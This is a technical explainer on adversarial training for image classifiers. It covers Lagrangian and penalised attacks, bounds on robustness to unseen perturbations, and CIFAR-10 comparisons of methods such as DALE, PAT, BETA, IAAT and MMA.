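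A rich model class nearly closes the duality gap. Suppose the class has only two models, and clean loss must be at most ρ = 0.6. Model A has a worst-case loss of 1 and a clean loss of 1, and model B has a worst-case loss of 3 and a clean loss of 0.2. Only B meets the requirement, so the constrained optimum is 3. The Lagrangian is 1 + 0.4ν for A and 3 − 0.4ν for B. The lower of the two is highest at ν = 2.5, where both equal 2, so the gap is 1. Now add a model whose outputs are halfway between those of A and B. Because the loss is convex, its worst-case loss is at most 2 and its clean loss is at most 0.6. It meets the requirement, and if its losses equal these limits, the gap closes.

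The bound may be loose for a real network. The slope of the cross-entropy is 100 where the correct class has a probability of 0.01, so M can be large. Uniform convergence is also less well established for the worst-case loss than for the ordinary loss, though Robey and colleagues cite growing evidence that it holds for deep networks. A strict requirement (a small ρ) can loosen the bound further. If some model has zero clean loss and an average worst-case loss of 4, the optimal multiplier for the full distribution is at most 4/ρ, which is 8 for ρ = 0.5 and 40 for ρ = 0.1.

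At least one minimiser of the Lagrangian is nearly feasible, but training may find a different one. In the example, A also minimises the Lagrangian at ν = 2.5, but its clean loss is 0.4 over the limit. Training might switch between A and B as ν moves around 2.5. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed this kind of oscillation in a task with several fairness constraints. After accuracy had settled, the model violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations they plotted.

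Elenter and colleagues prove that, under stronger conditions that include smooth losses, every minimiser at the optimal multiplier nearly satisfies the constraints if the model class is rich enough. A worst-case loss may not be smooth, because the worst perturbation can jump as the model changes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to adversarial training. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves near-optimality and near-feasibility for an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty for violating the constraints.

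Proposition 4.4 does not cover perturbations outside Δ, because P and D are both defined by the worst case within it. The theory allows any Δ, so a developer could include warps or recolourings, but those would then be training attacks. Even within Δ, the guarantee holds only if the attack finds the true maximum, which nobody can ensure for a deep network.

### How DALE trains a model

Dual Adversarial Learning (DALE) is the practical algorithm. The multiplier ν starts at zero, and training repeats three steps.

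1. Starting from δ = 0, the algorithm takes several Langevin steps on each picture in a batch:

   δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign( ∇ log L(θ, x + δ, y) + √(2ηT) · ξ ) ]

   Π is the projection onto Δ, η the step size, ξ random noise and T a "temperature" that sets the amount of noise.

2. It changes the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures plus ν times the loss on the originals.

3. It updates the multiplier:

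   ν ← max(0, ν + η_d · (average clean loss − ρ))

Langevin methods sample from a distribution by moving towards regions of high probability while adding noise. They need only the gradient of the log-density. For the over-smoothed distribution, this gradient equals the gradient of the log of the loss, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

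With a dual step size η_d of 0.001, a clean loss 0.5 above the limit raises ν by 0.0005. Robey and colleagues tracked ν during a CIFAR-10 run. It rose until the model met the clean requirement, then fell, which shifted weight back to the worst-case loss.

The first step is close to a PGD step. Taking the logarithm of a positive loss doesn't change the sign of its gradient, so with T = 0 the update is exactly a PGD step. When T is above 0, the noise affects a colour value only if it is strong enough to flip the sign. On CIFAR-10 the noise coefficient √(2ηT) was 0.0001, and robustness began to decline at higher values.

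Accurate samples from the over-smoothed distribution would probably make poor training examples. That distribution makes a perturbation with a loss of 5 only 50 times as likely as one with a loss of 0.1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and damaging perturbations make up so little of the permitted set that nearly every sample would look like harmless noise. DALE's robustness therefore seems to come more from gradient ascent than from the distribution in the theory.

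For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues also replaced the worst-case cross-entropy with a measure of how much the model's output changes, as TRADES does. That measure is zero at δ = 0, where its logarithm is undefined, so an implementation needs a small random start or a similar fix. When DALE uses little noise and the same kind of loss as TRADES, it differs mainly in that it learns ν. Training takes roughly 420 seconds per pass through the data with either method.

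The 2021 paper says DALE outperforms the best earlier methods, while Robey's thesis says it performs similarly to them and sometimes better. Both sets of experiments tested only ℓ∞ attacks with the perturbation budget used in training, so the results don't show whether DALE helps against unseen attacks.

The only hint that DALE trains on unusual perturbations is a plot of MNIST perturbations along the two directions in which the pictures vary most. DALE's perturbations varied less than PGD's along the second direction, and Robey and colleagues infer that DALE's were stronger. But the plot is weak evidence because it shows only two of 784 directions, and every perturbation was still a small pixel change.

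A developer could combine the clean-loss constraint with a penalised attack, which Robey and colleagues did not try. Subtracting a penalty for perturbation size leaves the worst-case loss convex in the model's outputs, so a similar duality argument should apply.

### Robustness to most perturbations

In later work, which forms the second chapter of the thesis, Robey, Chamon and two colleagues replace the worst-case loss with a high percentile of the loss over random perturbations. Their *probabilistic robustness* objective uses the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share τ of these perturbations, where τ is a tolerance that they write as ρ. If 95 of 100 equally likely perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and five give a loss of 2, this number is 0.1 for τ = 0.05, while the worst case is 2.

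Percentiles are hard to optimise, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over the worst share τ of perturbations, known as the conditional value at risk. In the example this is 2 for τ = 0.05 and 1.05 for τ = 0.1. The algorithm computes it as

min over a of { a + E[ max(0, L − a) ] / τ }

This is a convex problem in the single number a, whatever the model.

The relaxation can remove much of the conflict with clean accuracy. For two classes with Gaussian data in d dimensions, Robey and colleagues prove that the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed 0 < τ ≤ 1/2, though it need not shrink at τ = 0.

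On CIFAR-10 the method reached 93.8% clean accuracy. For 88.6% of test images, it was correct on at least 99% of random perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 8, compared with 82.9% for DALE, the next best. But under PGD with the same budget, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 50.0% for DALE. An attacker searches for the rare perturbations that the tolerance ignores. The method therefore gives up protection even inside the permitted set, and it does nothing to extend protection to attacks outside it.

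### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

The third chapter of the thesis, joint work with Latorre and others, deals with the mismatch between loss and accuracy. Training lowers the cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on classification error. An attacker who raises an upper bound, however, may not cause any errors. The chapter therefore gives the two sides different objectives:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ], where δ* maximises the largest value of f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) over the wrong classes j

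Here f_j is the model's raw score for class j. The attacker maximises the same margin loss as in Azizmalayeri and Rohban's attack, and the defender still minimises the cross-entropy. The problem is called bilevel because the defender's problem depends on the solution to the attacker's, and non-zero-sum because one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

The attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 that means nine searches per picture, so training takes much more computation than with PGD. But training with BETA nearly eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures falls late in training. With ten attack steps in training and testing, the PGD-trained model's robust accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end. The BETA-trained model's fell only from 45.7%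 to 45.4%.

BETA is also a good test of robustness. On nine strong published defences, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast on average.

Robust overfitting concerns performance on new images under an attack used in training, so preventing it doesn't imply robustness to a new attack. All the tests used ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget of 8, and the chapter leaves other changes to the data for future work. But if attacking the margin makes training more effective, this could explain part of Azizmalayeri and Rohban's gain.

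## Does the theory predict robustness to unseen attacks?

Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that a fixed λ limits how fast the worst-case loss rises with the attacker's budget. If so, an unseen attack with a slightly different budget can't raise the loss much more than the training attack does.

### The envelope argument

For one picture and one model, let V(ε) be the highest loss that a perturbation of ℓ2 size at most ε can cause. By the shadow-price identity, V′(ε) = λ at the budget that corresponds to λ. Let δ* be the penalised attack's perturbation, δᵤ the worst perturbation from an unseen attack, and Δε the difference between their ℓ2 sizes. Then

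loss at δᵤ ≤ V(‖δᵤ‖) ≤ V(‖δ*‖) + λ · Δε + o(Δε)

The first step holds because δᵤ is one of the perturbations that V(‖δᵤ‖) covers. The second is a Taylor expansion, where o(Δε) is an error that becomes negligible compared with Δε as Δε shrinks. Training lowers V(‖δ*‖) and λ is fixed, so it should also limit the loss from the unseen attack, provided δᵤ is similar in ℓ2 size to δ*.

They cite *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) for the identity. That paper proves the formula for any choice set wherever the best value is differentiable in the parameter. Here, though, the parameter is the budget, which changes the choice set. *The Envelope Theorems* (Milgrom, 1999) describes a version for changing constraints, but it covers smooth concave problems, and a deep network's loss isn't concave. *A nonsmooth approach to envelope theorems* (Morand, Reffett and Tarafdar)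 extends the result to non-concave problems under a condition on the constraints.

Writing δ as εu, where u has size at most 1, avoids the difficulty because the set of allowed u doesn't depend on ε. Milgrom and Segal's formula then applies, and V′(ε) is the slope of the loss along the direction of the worst perturbation. Where the penalised objective peaks at a nonzero δ, that slope must equal λ, because otherwise lengthening or shortening δ would increase the objective. The identity therefore holds for deep networks too, wherever V and the loss are differentiable.

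### An exact inequality

A stronger result needs neither derivatives nor a small Δε. Suppose δ* exactly maximises ℓ(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂. Then for every δ,

ℓ(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ℓ(x + δ*) − λ‖δ*‖₂

and moving the penalty to the right gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x + δ*) + λ(‖δ‖₂ − ‖δ*‖₂)

This covers warps, recolourings and fog as well as pixel changes, because any altered image with the same dimensions as x equals x + δ for some δ.

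For example, suppose λ = 0.5 and δ* has size 1.3 and a margin loss of −0.5, so the model still classifies the picture correctly. A warp of ℓ2 size 1.5 then has a loss of at most −0.4, so it fails to fool the model. The bound stays below zero up to size 2.3. A recolouring that shifts all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, has size 3.3 and a bound of 0.5, so it might succeed.

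By the inequality, δ* is the worst perturbation of its size or smaller. This is a case of the general result in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, which calls multipliers "fail-safe" because any solution they produce solves a constrained problem, though they don't always produce a solution. The certificate that Sinha and colleagues compute for WRM is the same inequality with squared distance, averaged over pictures.

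### Finding the maximum

If the solver's result is η below the true maximum, the bound rises by η. With η = 1, the bound for the warp of size 1.5 goes from −0.4 to 0.6 and no longer rules out a mistake. Azizmalayeri and Rohban do not estimate η for their five-step attack. The attack also raises its penalty coefficient from 0.10λ to 0.63λ as it runs, so it is unclear which value to use in the inequality.

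With an unsquared penalty, a maximum may not exist. Restricting colours to their valid range guarantees one, but it may lie at an image of a different class. In the example, suppose such an image lies at distance 10 and has a margin loss of 8 under the original label. The penalised objective is 8 − 5 = 3 there and −1.15 at δ*. An exact solver would therefore choose that image over δ*, for example replacing a cat with a dog, and the model would be trained to label the dog as a cat.

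Five steps of decreasing size keep the perturbation near the original image, so the method probably benefits from not solving its stated problem exactly. If so, the inequality holds only within the region where δ* is the best choice, and an unseen attack may fall outside that region.

Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't give the guarantee that WRM gets from a high γ, because the unsquared norm has no curvature along a straight line away from the original image. Once λ exceeds the steepest slope of the loss, the method reduces to ordinary training.

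Even with an exact solver, the bound would be weak for many of the attacks in the experiments, because perturbations from different families differ so much in ℓ2 size. The Gaussian noise in the CIFAR-10 tests has a stated variance of 0.05, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 12 before clipping. In the example, the bound at that size is about 5, far above the threshold for a mistake, yet the penalised model classified 52.9% of the noisy pictures correctly. The bound can't explain that result, because it is the same for all perturbations of equal ℓ2 size, and random noise is much less damaging than a tuned attack of the same size.

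### A price selects a point on the loss curve

Suppose that V(ε) = 4ε − ε² for budgets up to 2, so the slope is 4 − 2ε. With a penalty of 2 per unit of size, the attacker chooses size 1 and causes a loss of 3. With a penalty of 1, the attacker chooses size 1.5 and causes a loss of 3.75. Lowering the penalty lowers the slope at the chosen point but doesn't change the curve.

Only the update to the model's parameters changes the curve. It lowers the loss at the chosen point, but the objective doesn't directly reward a lower slope around that point. A much weaker model with V(ε) = 10ε − ε² also has a slope of 1 at the point selected by a Lagrange multiplier of 1, but that point is at size 4.5, where the loss is 24.75.

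Azizmalayeri and Rohban claim that a lower λ gives a tighter bound on the loss from unseen attacks. On the first curve, this is true for large attacks and false for small ones:

| Size of unseen attack | True worst loss | Bound at λ = 2 | Bound at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |

The bound is tightest when the training perturbation has the same size as the unseen one. A low penalty on perturbation size helps against larger attacks because it leads to larger training perturbations.

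The Taylor version of the argument also works for fixed-budget training, because the slope of V at the training budget can take the place of λ. A penalty sets the same slope for every picture, while a budget sets the same maximum perturbation size. The argument doesn't show why equal slopes should protect better than equal maximum sizes.

### Effective multipliers

To check the theory, Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated how fast the adversarial loss rises with the budget in seven CIFAR-10 models. They call this rate the effective λ. The table sets their estimates against each model's unseen mean accuracy:

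| Model | Mean effective λ | Standard deviation | Unseen mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 penalty | 0.38 | 0.43 | 55.4% |
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget | 0.63 | 0.54 | 40.8% |
| PAT | 0.76 | 0.90 | 49.4% |
| Fixed ℓ2 budget | 0.86 | 0.87 | 47.7% |
| IAAT | 0.96 | 1.99 | 42.4% |
| DDN | 1.14 | 0.84 | 36.1% |
| MMA | 1.65 | 1.72 | 45.2% |

Their own model has the lowest slope and the highest accuracy, as they predicted. The other models fit the prediction poorly. The ℓ∞ model has the second-lowest slope but the second-worst accuracy, and MMA has the highest slope but the fourth-best accuracy. The rank correlation between low slope and high accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, is 0.5 over all seven models and 0.2 without their own. With seven models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

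IAAT, DDN and MMA all adapt the perturbation to each picture, yet they have the three highest slopes, so varying the size of the perturbation doesn't flatten the loss by itself. The fixed penalty weight didn't produce equal slopes either. Relative to its mean, the slope varies slightly more between pictures for the penalised model than for the fixed ℓ2 model. This would be less surprising if Azizmalayeri and Rohban measured all the slopes at the same budget, but their definition doesn't specify the budget.

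Slopes are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on the scale of the outputs. Halving all of a classifier's raw scores halves the slope of its margin loss without changing any prediction.

Comparing accuracy at several budgets avoids the scale problem. As the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.75 to 1.25, the penalised model's accuracy fell by 15.9 points and the fixed ℓ2 model's by 14.7. As the ℓ∞ budget rose from 6 to 10, their accuracy fell by 19.0 and 16.9 points respectively. The penalised model lost accuracy slightly faster even though it had less than half the slope. Its advantage was already present at the smallest budgets.

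### A general theory of unforeseen adversaries

The envelope argument compares perturbations by their ℓ2 size. A more general theory would need to relate attacks of different kinds. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied learning when the perturbation set is unknown but the learner can query an attacker during training. They left open the question of when robustness carries over to a different attacker at test time.

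Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) study that question in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They call the set of perturbations used in training the source threat model, S, and the set available to the attacker at test time the target threat model, T. An adversary is unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. They aim to keep the worst-case loss on T close to that on S.

Their bound uses the *variation* of the network's features, h:

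variation over T = E[ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is the average, over pictures, of the largest distance between the features of any two permitted alterations. The worst alterations in S and T both belong to T, so on average their features can't be further apart than this. If the loss changes by at most M per unit of change in the features, then

worst-case loss on T ≤ worst-case loss on S + M · variation over T

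When the features are the raw class scores and the loss is the cross-entropy, M is √2. If the loss under the training attack is 0.5 and the variation is 0.8, the loss under the unseen attack is at most about 1.63.

A developer who doesn't know T can't measure the variation over it. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an *expansion function*, which converts the variation over S into an upper bound on the variation over T. The same function must work for every feature extractor in the model class, and the bound must approach zero as the variation over S does. For example, if the extractor is linear and T has twice the ℓ2 budget of S, the variation doubles too, so the function is s(v) = 2v. They prove that a linear expansion function also exists for linear extractors when T adds another ℓp set to S, provided that the ratio of the extractor's largest singular value to its smallest is bounded.

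In ordinary training, S contains only the original picture. The variation over S is then zero for every model, while the variation over T can be anything, so no expansion function exists. A similar problem can arise in adversarial training, because a flexible enough network could give constant outputs over all small pixel changes and still give very different outputs when the picture is warped.

Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models for each type of training attack, and a line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. But their plots cover only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets, so they don't show whether this holds for warps. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that no one has proved that an expansion function exists for neural networks, and that the bounds can be too loose to predict the loss from unseen attacks.

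### Variation regularisation

The theory suggests adding the variation over the training attack to the objective:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ ∈ S of L(θ, x′, y) + w · max over x′, x″ ∈ S of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

Here w is a fixed weight that penalises movement in the model's outputs, whereas λ in the penalised attack penalises movement in the picture. The second maximisation searches for two perturbations at once.

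Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models with and without this term. They counted an image as correct under warps only if the model also withstood the training attack, so that every set of test attacks was larger than the set used in training. The union column adds recolouring and larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Clean | Training attack | With warps | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
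| Fixed ℓ2 budget | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with variation term | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with variation term | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The term greatly improved robustness to warps, even though training included none. It lowered clean accuracy by 3 points in the ℓ2 case and 10 in the ℓ∞ case.

Adding the term to PAT-AlexNet with an LPIPS budget of 0.5 raised union accuracy over four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. The PAT-self variant with the same clean accuracy reached a union accuracy of 8.1%. With an LPIPS budget of 1, PAT already had a union accuracy of 27.8%, and the term added only 1 point.

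### A newer bound, and what it implies for multipliers

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, drop the requirement that T contain S. For any two attacks, let d₁ and d₂ be the greatest distances they can move the raw scores from their values on the original picture. If attack 1 causes the higher average loss, then, with high probability,

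L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of (d₁ + d₂) + sampling error

They infer that reducing d₂ for a known attack should help against an unseen one. The inequality alone doesn't support this, because it holds without the d₂ term. If the known attack truly maximises the loss and may leave the picture unchanged, L₂ is at least the clean loss. L₁ exceeds the clean loss by at most M times the average of d₁, so it exceeds L₂ by no more than that, whatever d₂ is. Reducing d₂ in training helps against the unseen attack only if d₁ falls too, which is the kind of link we assume when we use an expansion function.

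In their experiments, the two distances did seem to fall together. They trained larger CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ2 attacks with a fixed budget and compared several penalties on movement in the raw scores. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) penalises the distance to the most distant output the attack can produce. The noise versions use random changes, with no search for a damaging one. The averages below cover 12 attacks, including the training attack:

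| Added penalty | Clean | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| Variation | 90.0% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| ALR | 89.6% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| Uniform noise | 88.3% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 86.9% | 49.3% | 4.2% |

About 60% of ALR's gain in average accuracy comes from warps and recolouring, the same families that account for most of the ℓ2 penalty's lead over fixed-budget ℓ2 training on both datasets. A method can therefore produce a similar pattern of gains while keeping a hard budget on every perturbation. Random noise works about as well on average, although it lowers clean accuracy more. This suggests that the general stability of the outputs matters more than how the attacker searches.

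Neither bound contains a Lagrange multiplier, so a penalised attack can improve the guarantee only by lowering the training loss or by making the outputs move less under the unseen attack. The effective λ is at best an indirect measure of that movement, because it concerns ℓ2 attacks. A more direct test would measure how far warps and recolourings move the outputs of penalised and fixed-budget models with equal clean accuracy, after putting those outputs on a common scale.

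A corollary in the 2025 paper is more relevant to Robey and colleagues' constraint on clean loss. It bounds the loss under the worse of two attacks by the clean loss plus a multiple of the distances d₁ and d₂. Capping the clean loss at ρ limits the first term, but the multiplier ν does not limit the distance term. The experiments above suggest that reducing the distance term usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

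Recent theory for language models has a similar limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model's vulnerability is at most one minus its robustness if attacks stay within a set neighbourhood of the input. Prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model processes) and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) fall outside that neighbourhood. For these attacks, the paper instead fits a model to data, based on the observation that less robust language models are often more vulnerable.

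## Is the gain due to the penalty or to larger perturbations?

An exact penalised attack finds the worst perturbation of the size it uses for each picture, so a fixed-budget attack with that size as its budget for the same picture would do equally well. A penalised attack can therefore change training only through the sizes it gives to different pictures or through the way its imperfect search works.

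A penalty makes perturbation sizes vary across images, even when the average size stays the same. Without projection, the average can also rise. A developer could produce either effect without a Lagrange multiplier.

Training on larger perturbations isn't enough for robustness to unseen attacks if the perturbations are all of one narrow kind. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the budget for a CIFAR-10 model trained only on recolouring, its accuracy against recolouring rose from 65.0% to 81.2%, but its average accuracy against unseen attacks rose only from 3.1% to 5.3%. Doubling the budget for a model trained on warps raised the unseen average from 1.4% to 3.7%. If perturbation size explains the gains from PAT or the ℓ2 penalty, it does so only together with an attack that isn't limited to one kind of change.

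### PAT with and without projection

Fast-LPA, PAT's training attack, penalises LPIPS distances above ε but doesn't force pictures back inside that limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tested what happens when it does, using PAT-self on CIFAR-10. These are the percentages of pictures classified correctly:

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolouring | Unseen mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
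| ε = 0.5, no projection | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 45.6 | 21.9 |
| ε = 0.5, projection | 83.9 | 35.7 | 38.5 | 17.9 | 73.3 | 41.4 | 5.8 |
| ε = 0.4, no projection | 84.1 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 67.4 | 36.3 | 4.9 |

Projection cut union accuracy by almost three quarters. The paper's explanation was that an attack without projection has a larger effective budget than its stated ε. If so, training with a smaller ε and no projection should give about the same model as training with a larger ε and projection. The third model was trained to test this, and its results closely matched those of the second. The paper concluded that the effective size of the perturbations explains the gain.

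The two models have similar clean and union accuracy, but the projected model is 5 points ahead on the unseen mean and did better against each of the four attacks. So when clean accuracy is nearly equal, there is no sign that letting pictures end up outside the limit helps, and enforcing the limit may be slightly better. The evidence about effective perturbation size is indirect, because the paper doesn't report how far the training attacks moved the pictures.

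The larger perturbations mainly affected robustness to warps. At ε = 0.5, removing projection raised accuracy on StAdv, the warping attack, by 28.5 points and lowered accuracy on the other three attacks by 2 to 6 points. Union accuracy changed far more than average accuracy because the projected model was weakest against warps.

All three models used the penalty in training, so the experiment isolates the effect of projection, not of the penalty. Training PAT with PPGD, which has a hard LPIPS limit and no penalty, would be a more direct test, but it would be slow.

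The ablation of Fast-LPA's two schedules, also at ε = 0.5 and without projection, fits the same explanation:

| Penalty weight λ | Step size | Clean | StAdv | Unseen mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Shrinking | 82.4 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 21.9 |
| Rising | Constant | 82.7 | 39.7 | 48.1 | 17.2 |
| Constant | Shrinking | 85.1 | 27.8 | 42.1 | 8.1 |
| Constant | Constant | 82.1 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 19.6 |

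The third variant has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest union accuracy. If its constant λ was high, the penalty would have pushed each picture back as soon as it crossed the limit, and the shrinking steps would have let it settle close to ε. Projection has roughly the same effect, and the variant's results resemble those of the projected model. In the other variants, a low initial λ or large final steps could leave pictures well outside the limit. This explanation is tentative because Laidlaw and colleagues don't give the value of the constant λ, but it would account for why a constant λ did so much harm with shrinking steps and very little with constant ones.

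### The hidden budget in the ℓ2 attack

The five-step attack of Azizmalayeri and Rohban has no stated limit on perturbation size, but its step sizes prevent any colour value from moving more than 2.44α from where the starting noise put it, where α is the initial step size. With ten steps and the same overall decay, the limit would be 4.38α, so adding steps to improve the search also allows larger perturbations.

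We can put a rough lower limit on the unreported α. The attack's perturbations have an average ℓ2 size of 1.31 on the finished CIFAR-10 model. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, that is a change of about 6 per value on the 0–255 scale. If we ignore the noise, α must be at least 2.5 on that scale. For α to be that low, every colour value would have to move by the full amount in the same direction at every step, which is very unlikely. The true α is probably much larger, and the hidden budget correspondingly looser.

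A simple test of how much the penalty contributes to the gain would be to set λ to zero and lower α until the average perturbation was again 1.31. If the resulting model were just as robust, the penalty would be unnecessary. The preprint does not report this experiment.

The comparison with the fixed ℓ2 model is close to an equal-size one, because that model trained with a budget of 1.3 and the penalised attack's perturbations averaged 1.31. This counts against the simplest size explanation, that the penalised attack makes larger changes on average. However, the average includes pictures that the model misclassifies with confidence, which receive almost no perturbation. The model classifies 80.4% of test pictures correctly. If the average covers the test pictures and the misclassified ones received no perturbation, the others received 1.63 on average, a quarter more than the fixed budget.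 The true average for correctly classified pictures is probably between 1.3 and 1.63. Perturbation sizes earlier in training are unknown.

In PAT, larger perturbations helped against warps and slightly hurt against everything else. The ℓ2 penalty leads the fixed ℓ2 budget by 22 points on StAdv, a warping attack, but also by 16 points on recolouring and about 3 points on both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. If perturbation size has the same effect under ℓ2 as under LPIPS, it could account for the lead on warps but not for the rest. That assumption is doubtful, since the two distances allow different changes. Robustness to warps can also improve without larger perturbations. Dai and colleagues achieved large gains with a fixed budget by penalising movement in the model's outputs.

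### Smaller budgets for uncertain pictures

Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested directly whether uneven sizes help. They trained fixed-budget models whose limit depended on the probability that the model gave the correct class before the attack. Above 0.5, a picture received the full budget ε. Between 0.25 and 0.5 it received 0.55ε, between 0.1 and 0.25 it received 0.3ε, and below 0.1 only 0.03ε. The table compares these "threshold" models with others from the same CIFAR-10 experiment:

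| Training | Clean | StAdv | Recolouring | Noise | Unseen mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ℓ2 budget | 78.59 | 19.73 | 53.57 | 52.30 | 47.72 |
| ℓ2, early stopping | 74.90 | 24.87 | 57.98 | 49.74 | 48.77 |
| ℓ2, thresholds | 78.08 | 25.93 | 56.09 | 52.21 | 48.56 |
| MMA, ℓ2 | 82.07 | 27.74 | 49.97 | 39.67 | 45.16 |
| DDN, ℓ2 | 72.18 | 3.65 | 29.06 | 51.32 | 36.10 |
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget | 79.98 | 16.17 | 58.94 | 36.61 | 40.84 |
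| ℓ∞, early stopping | 79.36 | 17.62 | 58.98 | 40.72 | 41.95 |
| ℓ∞, thresholds | 80.90 | 22.31 | 62.59 | 50.08 | 44.52 |
| IAAT, ℓ∞ | 82.53 | 2.74 | 39.79 | 69.29 | 42.43 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 80.43 | 41.57 | 69.14 | 52.93 | 55.37 |

Thresholds raised the unseen mean by 3.7 points for ℓ∞, with about half of the gain coming from Gaussian noise alone. For ℓ2, the relevant comparison for an ℓ2 penalty, they raised it by only 0.8 points, or 11% of the penalised model's lead over the fixed ℓ2 budget. Early stopping gained slightly more, 14% of the lead, but had lower clean accuracy.

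Adaptive budgets and early stopping may work for related reasons, since both limit overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that adaptive budgets shrink for hard training images, which keeps the model from fitting them too closely. Neither remedy comes close to explaining the whole gain under ℓ2.

The threshold experiment tests only half of the idea. It shrinks the budget for uncertain pictures but treats a prediction with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99, whereas the penalised attack keeps making larger changes as confidence rises. The preprint also doesn't report whether ε differed between the threshold models and the ordinary ones.

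PAT includes a cruder version of the same idea, because it attacks only pictures the model already classifies correctly. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every picture instead, clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%, while union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8% and the unseen mean from 45.6% to 46.6%. Attacking only correctly classified pictures therefore protects clean accuracy but doesn't cause PAT's broad robustness.

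### IAAT, MMA and DDN

Three earlier methods go further and fit the perturbation to each picture separately.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, observe that no single budget suits every picture. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 around one CIFAR-10 bird includes images of deer, while other pictures keep their class under much larger changes. Their method, IAAT, therefore stores a separate budget for each training picture. Each time a picture comes up, IAAT attacks it with a slightly larger budget than last time. The budget grows if the model still classifies the picture correctly, and shrinks if the model fails even at the old budget. Training begins with about ten passes at a uniform budget, because a new network fails on almost every picture and the budgets would collapse. If the model misclassifies a picture without an attack, IAAT trains on that picture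 unaltered.

In Balaji and colleagues' own tests, the main benefit was higher clean accuracy. A ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. Its accuracy on randomly corrupted images rose from 73.7% to 78.8%. The loss of robustness was larger on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 gained 12 points of clean accuracy but lost 13 points against attacks at the full budget of 16.

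*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) tries to increase each image's margin, which is the distance from the image to the nearest point that the model misclassifies. It uses PGD to find an adversarial direction, then searches along that direction for the point where the prediction changes. Lowering the loss at that point pushes the decision boundary away from the image. Training stops doing this for an image once its margin reaches a set maximum.

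Ding and colleagues argue that a fixed budget can fail because, when it is larger than a picture's margin, lowering the loss at the edge of the budget may not increase the margin. In their ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of the sampled training pictures still had margins below 0.05 after training with a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA. With an ℓ∞ budget of 24, fixed-budget training collapsed to about 10% accuracy, which is chance. Raising the budget gradually from zero over 50 passes avoided the collapse and gave 58.4% clean accuracy. A method that adapts the perturbation size over time or between pictures can therefore include perturbations that would ruin training with a fixed budget.

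MMA was also more robust to large attacks. With a maximum margin of 32, it scored 47.2% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8 and 18.9% at size 16. A model trained at a fixed budget of 8 had similar clean accuracy and scored 46.5% and 12.3% under the same attacks.

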